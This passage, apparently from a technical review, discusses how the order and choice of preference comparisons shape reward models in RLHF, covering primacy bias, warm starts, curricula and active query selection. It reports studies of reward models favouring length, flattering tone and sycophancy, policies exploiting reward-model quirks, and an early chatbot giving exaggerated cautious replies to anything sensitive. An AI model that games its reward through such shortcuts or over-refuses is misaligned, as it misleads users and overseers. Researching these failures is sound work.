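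In an experiment on artificial data, a network that trained on everything from the start scored 0% on its worst group. After a balanced warm-up, adding the remaining data all at once gave 74%, and adding it gradually gave 93%. Part of the benefit seems to be stored outside the network's weights, in momentum, a running average of past updates that most training programs use to compute new ones. When Deng and colleagues cleared the momentum after the warm-up on Waterbirds, the network soon learned the background shortcut and its accuracy fell.

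A developer could try the same thing with comparisons by starting with pairs in which the longer reply wins half the time. But the method requires knowing the shortcut in advance and labeling which examples it gets right, which is easy for length but hard for a flattering tone.

### Agents that cannot use what they have collected

The most striking evidence comes from reinforcement learning. An agent that learns by trial and error stores its experiences in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it, so it can train on its earliest experiences for longer than on any others. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) asked whether overfitting to these early experiences could harm the rest of the learning process. They called this effect primacy bias.

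In the first experiment, an agent had to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After the agent had collected just 100 data points, the researchers updated it 100,000 times on those points alone, then let it train normally. It did not recover, even after nearly a million new steps of experience. Agents aren't normally trained this way, so the experiment shows only that lasting damage is possible.

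In the second, more informative experiment, the researchers trained an agent on the same task with nine updates per step of experience instead of the standard one, and it performed poorly. They then gave all the data it had collected to a fresh agent with the same settings, which improved quickly and approached the best possible performance. The data had been good enough, but the first network had lost the ability to learn from it.

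Their remedy was to reset part of the network at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. On 26 Atari games, resetting only the last of five layers raised a leading agent's typical score from 0.38 to 0.48. On simulated robotics tasks, the typical scores of two other agents rose from 501 to 656 and from 569 to 762. Performance dropped after each reset but soon recovered. The resets made little difference on tasks where the original agent already did well. Performance suffered badly when they also emptied the buffer.

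These results fit the case for pooling, because the harm was in the network's parameters and training a new network on all the data, as pooling prescribes, removed it. The results are a concern only for developers who keep training the same reward model from round to round. Even then the analogy is loose, because these agents learned partly from their own predictions of future reward and chose their own experience, whereas a reward model learns from recorded answers. The policy in iterated RLHF is a closer match, and some policies do fail to recover from early overoptimization.

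Later research has also changed the explanation. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed work on plasticity, a network's ability to adapt to new targets. They report that researchers have moved away from early overfitting towards causes that they can measure directly:

- Some units stop responding, or give nearly the same output for every input, and so no longer contribute to learning.
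- The weights grow large, which makes training less stable and can push units into that unresponsive state.
- The network's internal features lose rank, meaning that they collapse onto a few directions, so the network represents different situations in nearly the same way.

The survey doesn't settle which of these causes the others. Klein and colleagues doubt that many updates per step are the main cause of plasticity loss, because networks lose plasticity without them too. They also describe a method that rescales an agent's internal features to a fixed size. With this method, agents that had overfitted to a few early samples performed as well as agents that had not.

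Which comparisons come first matters if early overfitting is the cause. If the new explanation is right and the cause is dead units and overly large weights, the content of the first comparisons matters less than how long the network has trained and how much its data has shifted during training. In that case, reordering a fixed dataset would do little, but reinitializing the network would still help.

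### Starting from yesterday's parameters

Supervised learning, which is closer to reward modelling, shows a milder version of the same problem. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) compared image classifiers trained on half of a dataset until they had fitted it, and then on all of it, with classifiers trained on all of it from random starting weights. Both fitted the training data equally well, but those trained on half first usually did worse on new images. With one common optimizer, a standard 18-layer network trained on half first scored 74.4% on a set of ten kinds of object, compared with 78.0% when trained from random weights. On a harder set of a hundred kinds, the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%. On house numbers, an easier task, the difference was 0.1 percentage points.

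The researchers split the data at random, so the first half was not misleading. Training on that half first still did harm, even after only a few passes. Logistic regression, whose loss is convex, was not significantly harmed, as the theory behind pooling predicts. When images arrived in batches of 1,000 and the network trained to convergence after each batch, the disadvantage of warm starting grew as the data accumulated.

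Ash and Adams could close the gap by choosing other learning rates and batch sizes, but training then took about as long as starting afresh. They found a cheaper fix. Before each new round, they shrank every weight towards zero and added a little noise:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \text{noise}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident but mostly preserves its answers. Old and new examples then produce updates of similar size, whereas in an ordinary warm start new examples produce much larger updates than old ones.

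Reward models differ from these classifiers in two ways that should reduce the harm. They start from a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and Ash and Adams stress that their result doesn't contradict the well-known benefits of such pretraining. Developers also usually train reward models for only one pass over the data. Still, the result is a practical reason to start the reward model afresh in each round of iterated RLHF.

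### Shortcuts in reward models

None of the networks discussed so far was a reward model, but research on reward models leaves little doubt that they learn shortcuts. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found correlations between 0.55 and 0.72 between a reply's length and its score on three preference datasets. The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On a question-answering task, simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On a dialogue task, the figures were 64% with the length formula and 63% with ordinary RLHF.

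Singhal and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut by balancing the data, so that length differences were equally common in both directions. On the question-answering data, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On the dialogue data, the correlation barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.62. A balanced start may therefore be less useful for comparisons than for bird photographs. Removing the shortcut doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the real feature, at least when that feature is hard to learn and the labels are noisy.

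Length bias has persisted despite several attempts to fix it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between length and score in reward models trained to have no length bias. Reward models also learn other shortcuts. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, treat length, tone and sycophancy (agreeing with the user) as cases of one problem and penalise them together. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), shortcuts often occur together, so correcting for length alone can push a policy towards sycophancy or a confident manner instead. This resembles starvation in reverse, because a weaker shortcut takes over when a developer suppresses the stronger one.

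One result that does concern timing comes from *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which gives less weight to comparisons where the reward model relies on surface properties such as formatting and wordiness. To find these comparisons, the researchers replaced winning replies with copies that kept the content but neutralised those properties. A large change in the reward gap indicated that the model was relying on them. With a four-billion-parameter model, recalculating the weights throughout training raised accuracy on a benchmark from 69.0% to 73.1%, while calculating them once, before training, lowered it to 66.4%. The researchers argue that reliance on shortcuts emerges during training, so early measurements pick out the wrong comparisons.

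That fits the idea of a race between features, but none of these experiments varied the order of a fixed set of comparisons. They show that reward models are vulnerable to shortcuts, and Liu and colleagues show that the vulnerability develops over time. None of them shows that a misleading comparison does more harm at the start of training than at the end, let alone that the difference exceeds the variation between random seeds.

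The best evidence that early learning lasts in a reward model concerns pretraining, which happens before the model sees any comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. They used prompts that asked for a one-word answer, such as what the greatest thing ever is, and recorded the score each model gave to every possible word. Models built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The underlying language models already differed in the same way.

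To see whether comparisons would erase the gap between Gemma and Llama, one team trained reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. Over two passes through about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, before the first pass ended. In further runs, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's reward models kept a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

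Christian and colleagues varied the starting point and the amount of data, but not the order of the comparisons. Their results weaken the claim that enough comparisons will always erase the effects of earlier training. However, pretraining uses vastly more data than a few thousand early comparisons, so its effects may be much harder to erase.

### Unused features and spare capacity

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the real feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained a network on the Waterbirds image dataset. It got 73.8% right on its worst combination of bird and background, but the figure rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Even a network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds went from 38.4% on its worst combination to 94%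 on grey. Both networks could recognise the birds, but their last layer, which turns internal features into an answer, gave the background too much weight.

The repair is to refit the last layer on a small balanced dataset while keeping the rest of the model frozen. In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, this method scored 92.9% on Waterbirds, better than progressive data expansion, but it did worse than expansion on the other two datasets. A reward model also ends in a layer that turns internal features into a score, and refitting that layer on pairs balanced for length would take little compute. If the same result holds for reward models, a developer need not worry much about which comparisons came first.

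Kirichenko and colleagues also found a limit to refitting the last layer. They built images with a simple digit in the top half and a more complex picture in the bottom half, and made the digit predict the label perfectly. Earlier work had used such images to demonstrate simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely entirely on a simple feature even when a complex one predicts just as well. The networks did rely on the digit alone. Refitting the last layer still recovered the complex feature when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing. When it showed a car or a truck, refitting didn't recover the feature well unless the simple digit failed to match the label at least 1% of the time.

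That exception matters for comparisons because people sometimes prefer the shorter reply, and a few such cases may be enough for the network to keep representing the real feature. But judging whether an argument is sound is much harder than telling a car from a truck. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on realistic medical data and concluded that it can help the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

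Another reply is that primacy bias mostly affects networks with little spare capacity. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained small image classifiers in two phases. For the first 30,000 updates, a network trained on either the target task (target-first) or real images with random labels (target-last). For the next 120,000, both groups got three updates on the target task for every one on a new set of random labels. The researchers then measured how much worse the target-last networks did on the target task than the target-first networks.

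Narrow networks did substantially worse if they had first been trained on random labels, even after they had largely forgotten those labels. The gap shrank sharply as the networks got wider, until it hardly mattered which data came first. The units that were most active after the first phase of training were often the most active after the second, and this overlap generally shrank with width. Harwani and Zheng infer that a wide network can learn the new task with units that the old task did not use, whereas a narrow network has to repurpose units already in use.

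Harwani and Zheng trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and one billion parameters for 18,000, 54,000 and 86,000 steps respectively. The first half of training used either English or something else (code, mathematics, German or Finnish), and the second half was 75% English for all models. At all three sizes, the models that started on something else ended up clearly worse at predicting English. Harwani and Zheng had increased the training data along with model size, and they argue that all three sizes therefore remained short of capacity.

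A simpler explanation for part of that gap is that the English-first models spent 87.5% of their updates on English and the others only 37.5%, so the experiment changed the amount of English as well as the order. The researchers say that each phase was long enough for the models to converge, in which case the extra English should matter little. But the largest model processed only about 1.4 billion bytes of text in total, little more than one byte per parameter, and more English would probably have improved it. The image experiments have the same flaw to a lesser degree, with 80% of updates on the target task in one condition and 60% in the other.

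As a remedy, they replaced 30% of the updates, at random points throughout training, with updates on English data that would otherwise come later. This reduced the damage at every model size, and the one-billion-parameter models also got better at English and the other material combined. This remedy, too, resembles shuffling, so a developer who mixes comparisons from all rounds is already doing something similar.

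Reward models are hard to place on either side of this divide. They have billions of parameters and may train on fewer than 100,000 comparisons, which suggests ample capacity. However, Christian and colleagues trained theirs by low-rank adaptation, a common way to save memory that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. A reward model trained this way has far less capacity to learn from comparisons than its size suggests.

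## The case for training on easy comparisons first

If later comparisons only partly undo the effects of early ones, developers have a reason to choose the early ones carefully. Advocates of curricula would start with easy comparisons, in which one response is clearly better.

### Clean labels and an early direction

The argument starts from the premise that harder comparisons have noisier labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators make more mistakes as the true reward gap between two replies shrinks, and at a gap of 0.2 they pick the worse reply 45% of the time. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in a dataset of summaries whose annotators had rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 9. The researchers had a language model with 70 billion parameters judge 500 comparisons at each of four confidence levels. The model agreed with the annotators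 less often when they had been less confident. Some of those disagreements may be human mistakes, since the unsure annotators' choices were used as the correct answers.

The second part of the argument is that easy comparisons point the model in the right direction. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes preferences as a hierarchy and argues that a model should learn broad differences before fine details. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), which trains a model to answer online reviews, argues that a model should first see pairs of very different responses because they are easy to tell apart.

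It is less clear that hard comparisons do harm when they come first. The Bradley-Terry model allows for disagreement about close calls and is fitted to it, so a 55 to 45 split is best fit by a small reward gap. A wrong label also doesn't have a weaker effect when it comes later. An untrained model gives both replies an even chance of being preferred, so every comparison starts with a multiplier of 0.5 on its update. Once the model scores the better reply 0.5 higher, the multiplier is 0.38 for a correct label and 0.62 for a wrong one.

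Training on easy comparisons first may protect a reward model from noisy labels because the clean labels have already moved the weights too far for a few mistakes to reverse. Many training programs also take smaller steps towards the end, so later comparisons change the model less. In that case, a curriculum works partly by giving easy comparisons more weight, and a developer might get the same benefit by shuffling the data and weighting the easy pairs more heavily.

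### Curricula before preference learning

The idea of starting with easy examples is much older than reward models. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) traces the first experiment to 1927, when researchers taught dogs a visual task with and without a curriculum. Animal trainers still build up to hard tasks in stages, and training often fails completely without those stages. Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues brought the idea into modern machine learning with *Curriculum Learning* (2009), which proposed that moving from easy to hard examples helps a deep network find a better local minimum of its loss.

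Later experiments mostly found small gains. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tested thousands of orderings of three kinds: easy first, hard first, and a control in which the training set grew over time but the examples came in random order. On standard benchmarks the curricula helped only marginally, and random order did as well or better. They concluded that any benefit came from the growing training set. Easy-first training, unlike hard-first, did help when training time was short or the data were noisy.

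Preference training fits those exceptions fairly well, since it is often short and annotators often disagree. The weak results on standard benchmarks are therefore little evidence against using curricula for comparisons. The random-order control is still necessary, because training in stages could help regardless of what the stages contain.

A recent experiment on a different task suggests that curricula may make training steadier without improving the best result. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), language models learned to design neural networks. Random order matched or beat the curriculum's best score at most steps, but its results varied more between epochs. After one epoch in random order, none of the 15 designs worked. A developer who tests every saved version of a model and keeps the best one would lose little from this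 variation.

### How to measure difficulty

A curriculum needs a way to tell easy comparisons from hard ones. Annotators' confidence is the most direct measure, but many datasets don't include it. Some include a quality rating for each response, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) uses the difference between those ratings, which takes almost no extra computation.

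Another option is to score both responses with an outside reward model and treat pairs with a large reward gap as easy. Lin and colleagues found that the gap under a 70-billion-parameter reward model tended to rise with annotators' confidence. However, running such a large model on a whole dataset takes a lot of compute, and a pair that is easy for it may still be hard for a two-billion-parameter model.

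The developer can also measure the gap with the reward model being trained. This measure follows what the model currently finds easy, but the program has to keep recalculating it. With four stages, it scores the whole dataset before the first stage, the remaining three quarters before the second and the remaining half before the third, or 2.25 times the dataset in total. A large gap also doesn't mean the model is right. A reward model that has already learned to favour length will have a large gap wherever one reply is much longer.

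In DPO, the corresponding measure is the implicit reward gap, the difference between the scores that the policy, acting as its own reward model, gives the two replies. The gap is zero for every pair at the start of training, because the policy and the reference model are identical, so a developer has to train the policy a little first or measure the gap with another model.

### Building difficulty into the data

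Lin and colleagues avoided scoring by creating comparisons whose difficulty follows from how they were made. Their method, Curriculum-RLAIF, is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces human annotators.

The model to be improved answers prompts with no guidance, with an instruction to answer well, and with an instruction to answer badly. In the paper's example, a user complains about a neighbour's loud music. The model offers sympathy when told to answer well and swears about the neighbour when told to answer badly. Two unguided responses are both acceptable, so choosing between them is harder. The training data come in four stages, each built from a quarter of the prompts.

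| Stage | Expected winner | Expected loser | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | Guided to be good | Guided to be bad | Assumed |
| 2 (intermediate) | Unguided | Guided to be bad | Assumed |
| 3 (intermediate) | Guided to be good | Unguided | Assumed |
| 4 (hard) | Either of two unguided responses | The other one | A 70-billion-parameter judge |

Only the last stage needs a judge, so labelling costs about a quarter as much as usual. The researchers used GPT-4o to check the assumed labels in the intermediate stages. For the largest of their three models, GPT-4o chose the expected loser in only 1% to 3% of pairs. For the smallest, it chose the expected loser in 11% to 15% and rated another 7% to 14% as ties. The assumed labels were therefore fairly noisy for the smallest model, which was less able to follow the instruction to answer well or badly.

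They trained a reward model on the four stages in order, then used it to train a policy with PPO. GPT-4o compared the policy's responses with those of the model it started from, on 1,000 prompts. The table shows how often the policy won, averaged over five runs, first for conventional training and then for the curriculum.

| Starting model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
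| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 83% → 92% | 86% → 93% | 80% → 88% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 88% → 93% | 90% → 95% | 85% → 92% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 91% → 96% | 93% → 97% | 90% → 95% |

The reward models improved too. With the Llama model, accuracy against human labels rose from 71% to 77% on harmlessness, from 76% to 81% on helpfulness and from 82% to 89% on summaries. The gains were largest on comparisons where annotators had been unsure. Research on shortcuts raised the worry that a model trained first on kind and rude replies might learn little besides tone. These results partly address that worry, because a model that had learned little besides tone should have done worse on close calls.

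The table doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the two methods used different comparisons, though the same number of them. Conventional training used only pairs of unguided responses, with labels from the judge, while three quarters of the curriculum's pairs included a guided response. Lin and colleagues also ran their four stages in reverse and in a random order, and both did worse.

They came closer to a fair test of difficulty measures when they sorted unguided pairs into four stages by reward gap, largest first. With the Gemma model, the win rate on harmlessness was 83% under conventional training, 90% when pairs were sorted by the gap under the model in training, 88% with the gap under an outside model, and 86% with DPO's implicit gap. With the Llama model, it was 88% under conventional training and 89%, 85% and 90% under the three orderings, respectively. The outside model's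 ordering also did slightly worse than conventional training on helpfulness for both larger models. Easy-first order was not reliably better on this kind of data, and its effect depended on how difficulty was measured.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether training harmed the policy's general abilities. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, conventional training lowered the starting model's scores by 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points, while the curriculum raised them by 0.1 to 1.8 points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, conventional training changed scores by −0.6 to +0.2 points, while the curriculum raised them by 0.6 to 0.9 points.

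Their explanation is that hard, noisy comparisons early in training cause erratic updates that damage what a model learned in pretraining. That could be true of the reward model, but the tests measured the policy, which trained on a finished reward model's scores and never on the comparisons. A better reward model could do less harm to the policy's other abilities, but an equally good one trained in any order should have the same advantage.

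### Curricula for DPO

The explanation fits DPO better, because DPO uses the comparisons to update the policy directly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes Curri-DPO, which starts with four responses to each prompt, ranked by a person or a language model. It trains in three stages, pairing the best response first with the worst, then with the third-best and finally with the second-best.

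This ranks difficulty only within a prompt. The best and worst answers to a simple factual question might be nearly identical, while the top two answers to another prompt differ a lot. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* therefore puts all pairs on a single scale of difficulty that depends on the model.

Curri-DPO also replaces the reference model with the current policy after each stage. This resets the implicit gaps to zero, so every pair in the next stage starts with a multiplier of 0.5 again. The penalty for drifting is then measured from the new reference model instead of the original one. A comparison with ordinary DPO would therefore not separate the effects of the order from the effects of these resets.

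Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, included a control for this. They argue that the gap between responses captures only half of what makes a comparison hard, because the prompt can be hard too. They measure the gap as the difference between quality scores from GPT-4. For the prompt, they generate ten responses and calculate each one's perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The prompt's complexity is the standard deviation of those values:

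$$\text{PC}(x) = \operatorname{StdDev}_{i=1,\dots,10}\big(\text{PPL}(y^{(i)} \mid x)\big).$$

An easy prompt could get a high value if people can answer it in many ways. Still, the measure had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings of complexity on 500 prompts, and almost no correlation with the gap between responses.

The researchers divided each measure into three levels, giving a grid of nine stages. The best fixed order on their main dataset moved diagonally across the grid, so that prompts and choices became harder together. They also tested a version that selected the stage expected to most reduce loss on held-out pairs, and the resulting order was close to the fixed diagonal one.

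As a control, they assigned comparisons to the nine stages at random and kept everything else the same, including the rule for updating the reference model. The table shows results for a Llama model with eight billion parameters, averaged over five seeds. MT-Bench scores the quality of conversations, and Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers on difficult questions.

| Training | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
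|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 8.15 | 35.2% |
| Nine stages, assigned at random | 8.08 | 34.5% |
| Ordered by prompt complexity only | 8.12 | 35.9% |
| Ordered by gap only | 8.28 | 38.5% |
| Ordered by both, fixed diagonal | 8.48 | 41.2% |
| Ordered by both, chosen during training | 8.52 | 41.8% |

The diagonal curriculum beat the random stages by 0.40 on MT-Bench, many times the standard deviation between seeds, and by 6.7 points on Arena-Hard, several times the standard deviation. This is good evidence that what went into each stage mattered. People also preferred the answers of the model trained with the diagonal curriculum to those of standard DPO in 58% of comparisons, and preferred standard DPO's answers in 27%.

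The gain from ordering by gap alone is less certain. Li and colleagues also trained a baseline on all pairs in random order, and it scored 7.98 on MT-Bench, 0.17 below standard DPO. They attribute the low score to adding data without structure. The gap-only curriculum beat standard DPO by 0.13, which is less than the difference between these two baselines, neither of which used a curriculum.

Their explanation of why the curriculum works is also doubtful. They argue that pairs with a small quality difference make updates erratic because the multiplier swings between values near 0 and near 1, but an implicit gap near zero keeps the multiplier near 0.5. In their own measurements, gradients varied about half as much on the pairs with the smallest quality difference as on those with the largest, unless the group labels refer to difficulty rank rather than quality difference.

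The conditions that Wu and colleagues identified seem to apply here. When Li and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels at random, standard DPO lost 0.47 points on MT-Bench and the diagonal curriculum lost 0.30. With half the data, the curriculum scored 8.25, higher than standard DPO with all of it. But the noise result doesn't quite support the usual argument for easy-first training, because random reversals affect easy and hard comparisons equally, so the first stages were no cleaner than the last.

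Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on image generators in *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models*. They generated 500 images for each prompt, scored them with a reward model and sorted pairs into five groups by the difference in score. Training started with the group that had the largest differences and added the others one at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

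The curriculum raised scores on every task compared with DPO on randomly drawn pairs, though some gains were tiny. On the first dataset, the faster of two image generators scored 0.755 instead of 0.750 on matching the prompt and 6.64 instead of 6.47 on visual appeal. These scores come from the same reward models that sorted the pairs, so the ratings by nine people are more convincing. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the faster generator's images 3.44 for matching the prompt, up from 2.85 with ordinary DPO. They rated the other generator's images 3.66 for visual appeal, up from 2.91. Most of that second gain came from avoiding the harm done by ordinary DPO, which had lowered the rating from 3.51 before any preference training.

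The curriculum took up only the first 1,600 of 10,000 updates. Training started with one group and added another every 400 updates, then drew from all five for the remaining 8,400. If the order of those first 1,600 updates caused the whole gain, that would strongly support the view that early comparisons have lasting effects. But the method also leaves out pairs whose scores are too close, to keep the generator from learning the reward model's quirks, and some of the gain may come from that filter.

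### Curricula for steps of reasoning

Other reward models, called process reward models, score a solution one step at a time. Developers use them to train or guide systems that solve mathematics problems. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that these models give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. One leading model accepted 69% of the wrong steps in a benchmark.

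Their remedy, PRISM, trains on pairs of possible next steps, one correct and one incorrect, that follow the same partial solution. It orders the pairs by

$$r(\text{correct step}) - r(\text{incorrect step}),$$

where both scores come from the model that is about to be trained and lie between 0 and 1. Training starts with differences above 0.5 and works down to about 0.1. Because the difference has a sign, it also shows which pairs the model gets wrong, and PRISM discards those as too hard to learn from reliably. This is an odd choice for a method meant to stop a model from overrating wrong steps, since the discarded pairs are exactly the ones in which it does so.

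The full method lowered the share of wrong steps that the model accepted from 69% to 47%, but raised the share of correct steps it rejected from 4% to 13%. Very little of the improvement came from the order of the pairs. Training on pairs instead of single steps reduced the share of accepted wrong steps from 69% to 61%. With the same 12,000 pairs, adding the curriculum reduced it from 61.1% to 60.6% and raised the overall benchmark score from 67.0 to 67.3.

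The rest of the drop came after Agrawal and colleagues expanded the dataset to 132,000 pairs. They made many of the new pairs by taking a later step from the same solution and labeling it a wrong next step because it comes too soon. They trained on the larger dataset only with the curriculum, so their results don't show whether the order mattered more at that size.

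## The case for asking about what the current policy does

While a curriculum orders existing comparisons, the fourth view is about which new ones to collect. Its advocates want developers to keep asking about the policy's current behavior, because the reward model may learn a great deal from a question at the start of a project but almost nothing from the same question a month later.

### Why the useful question changes

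Part of the reason follows from the loss, in which the multiplier on each update is the probability the model gave to the losing response. Suppose the model gives A a probability $p$ of winning and is right about that. A wins with probability $p$, in which case the multiplier is $1-p$, and B wins with probability $1-p$, in which case it is $p$. The average is

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

A comparison teaches the reward model less when the model can already predict the answer. The expected size of the loss gradient with respect to the reward difference is 0.5 for an even pair, 0.095 when the model is 95% sure and 0.02 when it is 99% sure. Early in training, a simulated robot spends most of its time on the floor, so a clip of it standing up is worth asking about. Once the reward model reliably scores standing above lying down, fifty more comparisons of that kind hardly change it. It next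 needs to learn what a good walk looks like, and clips of walking aren't available until the robot can stand.

The reward model also has little data on the policy's new behaviour. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saw signs of this in an early Anthropic chatbot. They trained two reward models on separate parts of their data and used only one to train the policy. The two agreed at first, but later the one used in training gave the policy higher scores than the other. The researchers blame a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring replies. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, similarly argues that the first policy's replies mostly deserve low scores, so a reward model trained on them is poorly calibrated for better ones.

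At an earlier stage of the Anthropic project, the reward model learned what to avoid when answering harmful requests but little about what a very good answer looks like, because crowdworkers had tried to draw harmful replies out of the chatbot and picked the more harmful reply in each pair. Many of the resulting policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user sounded unhappy. Their replies to harmful prompts already scored near the top of the range in the comparison data, so the reward model had little data for distinguishing a curt refusal from a thoughtful one.

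### Rules for choosing a query

Christiano and colleagues chose queries by ensemble disagreement. A developer trains $K$ reward models that differ in their random starting weights or in the sample of comparisons they train on, then asks about the pairs on which their predictions differ most. If model $k$ gives A a probability $p_k$ of beating B, and $\bar p$ is the average over the models, the variance of the predicted preference is

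$$\operatorname{Var}_k[p_k] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - \bar p)^2.$$

Christiano and colleagues used three models and considered ten candidate pairs for every pair they showed to a person. They called their rule for choosing which pair to show a crude approximation. Ideally, a program would choose the question whose answer is expected to improve the policy most, but that would mean working out which policy each possible answer leads to.

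Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, a method for training simulated robots, tried a rule that can work with a single reward model. It picks the pairs with the highest entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which are the pairs where the predicted preference is closest to 50%. The table applies both rules to three invented pairs, using the average prediction for the entropy.

| Predictions of three reward models | Entropy | Variance |
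|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 10%, 50%, 90% | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 95%, 95%, 95% | 0.20 | 0 |

Entropy doesn't distinguish between the first two pairs. But the responses in the first pair may be equally good, in which case another answer would be random and the reward model would learn nothing from it. In the second pair, at least two of the models must be wrong, and an answer helps show which. Variance separates these cases, but it requires training several models. It also misses mistakes that all the models share, and three models trained on much the same data may share many.

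In *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) used 2,000 queries to compare these rules on a simulated four-legged robot. The simulated teacher could declare a tie, and both uncertainty rules produced more ties than random selection. The robots trained with the uncertainty rules still walked better, which suggests that the remaining answers were more useful. A rule that spread the queries as widely as possible over the robot's behaviour did no better than random selection. On easier tasks, random queries often do as well as any of these rules.

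None of these rules considers whether the policy still behaves as it does in the clips. A recency rule considers only that. It draws pairs at random from the last $N$ trajectories, or recorded runs of behaviour:

$$(A, B) \sim \text{Uniform}(\text{clips from the last } N \text{ trajectories}).$$

Developers must also decide how fast to ask. Christiano and colleagues slowed down over time, halving the number of queries per step each time the number of steps doubled. They wanted a good reward model from the start, but also some queries left for behaviour that the policy had yet to learn. *B-Pref* tested schedules that began with twice or half the usual number of queries but kept the same total. In most tasks, neither brought a large gain. Every schedule still spread its queries over training, so this result doesn't show whether developers need to keep asking.

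### Varied behaviour before the first question

Asking about the current policy works badly at the very start. An untrained robot twitches at random, its clips all look much alike, and people can hardly tell which is better. PEBBLE therefore postpones the first query until the robot has explored. During this phase, the robot earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert,$$

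where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s$ among those the robot has already visited. A state far from all the others earns a high reward. After about 10,000 steps of this, the questions begin. PEBBLE also rescores all the robot's stored experience each time the reward model changes, so the policy can keep learning from old behaviour without relying on outdated scores.

On three movement tasks, PEBBLE used 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher and matched agents trained on the true reward. A newer version of Christiano and colleagues' method, with up to 2,100 answers, fell short of its own counterpart trained on the true reward. In a separate trial with human answers, PEBBLE taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 queries. Christiano and colleagues had used 900, though with a different learning algorithm.

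Adding the exploration phase to the older method improved it on two of the three tasks. Lee, Smith and Abbeel argue that varied clips let the teacher give more useful answers. But exploration also gives the policy practice in moving before anyone judges it, and their experiments don't separate the effect of this practice from the effect of better first questions.

### New comparisons from each new chatbot

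Language model developers usually use rounds of iterated RLHF to keep collecting preferences about what the current policy does. Bai and colleagues trained new reward models and policies on the old and new comparisons together. They did this about once a week, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to running such rounds with open models, adds that each round explores kinds of replies that the original data never covered.

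The chatbots from later rounds were clearly better, but they had about 20% more data and improved training settings. To remove those differences, Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. One reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons from the early period, mostly between replies from models that had not yet gone through RLHF. The other trained on the same total, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources:

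- the early period,
- rejection sampling, in which a program generates several replies and keeps those that the reward model scores highest,
- policies from the later rounds.

The researchers then used each reward model to train a 52-billion-parameter policy for helpfulness only, with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

This is good evidence that later comparisons are more useful than additional early ones. It is weaker evidence for asking only about the current policy, because a third of the mixture was early data and another third came from rejection sampling. The researchers also ran each condition only once and drew its reinforcement learning prompts mainly from its own dataset, so the two policies trained on different prompts. They did not test different training orders on a fixed dataset.

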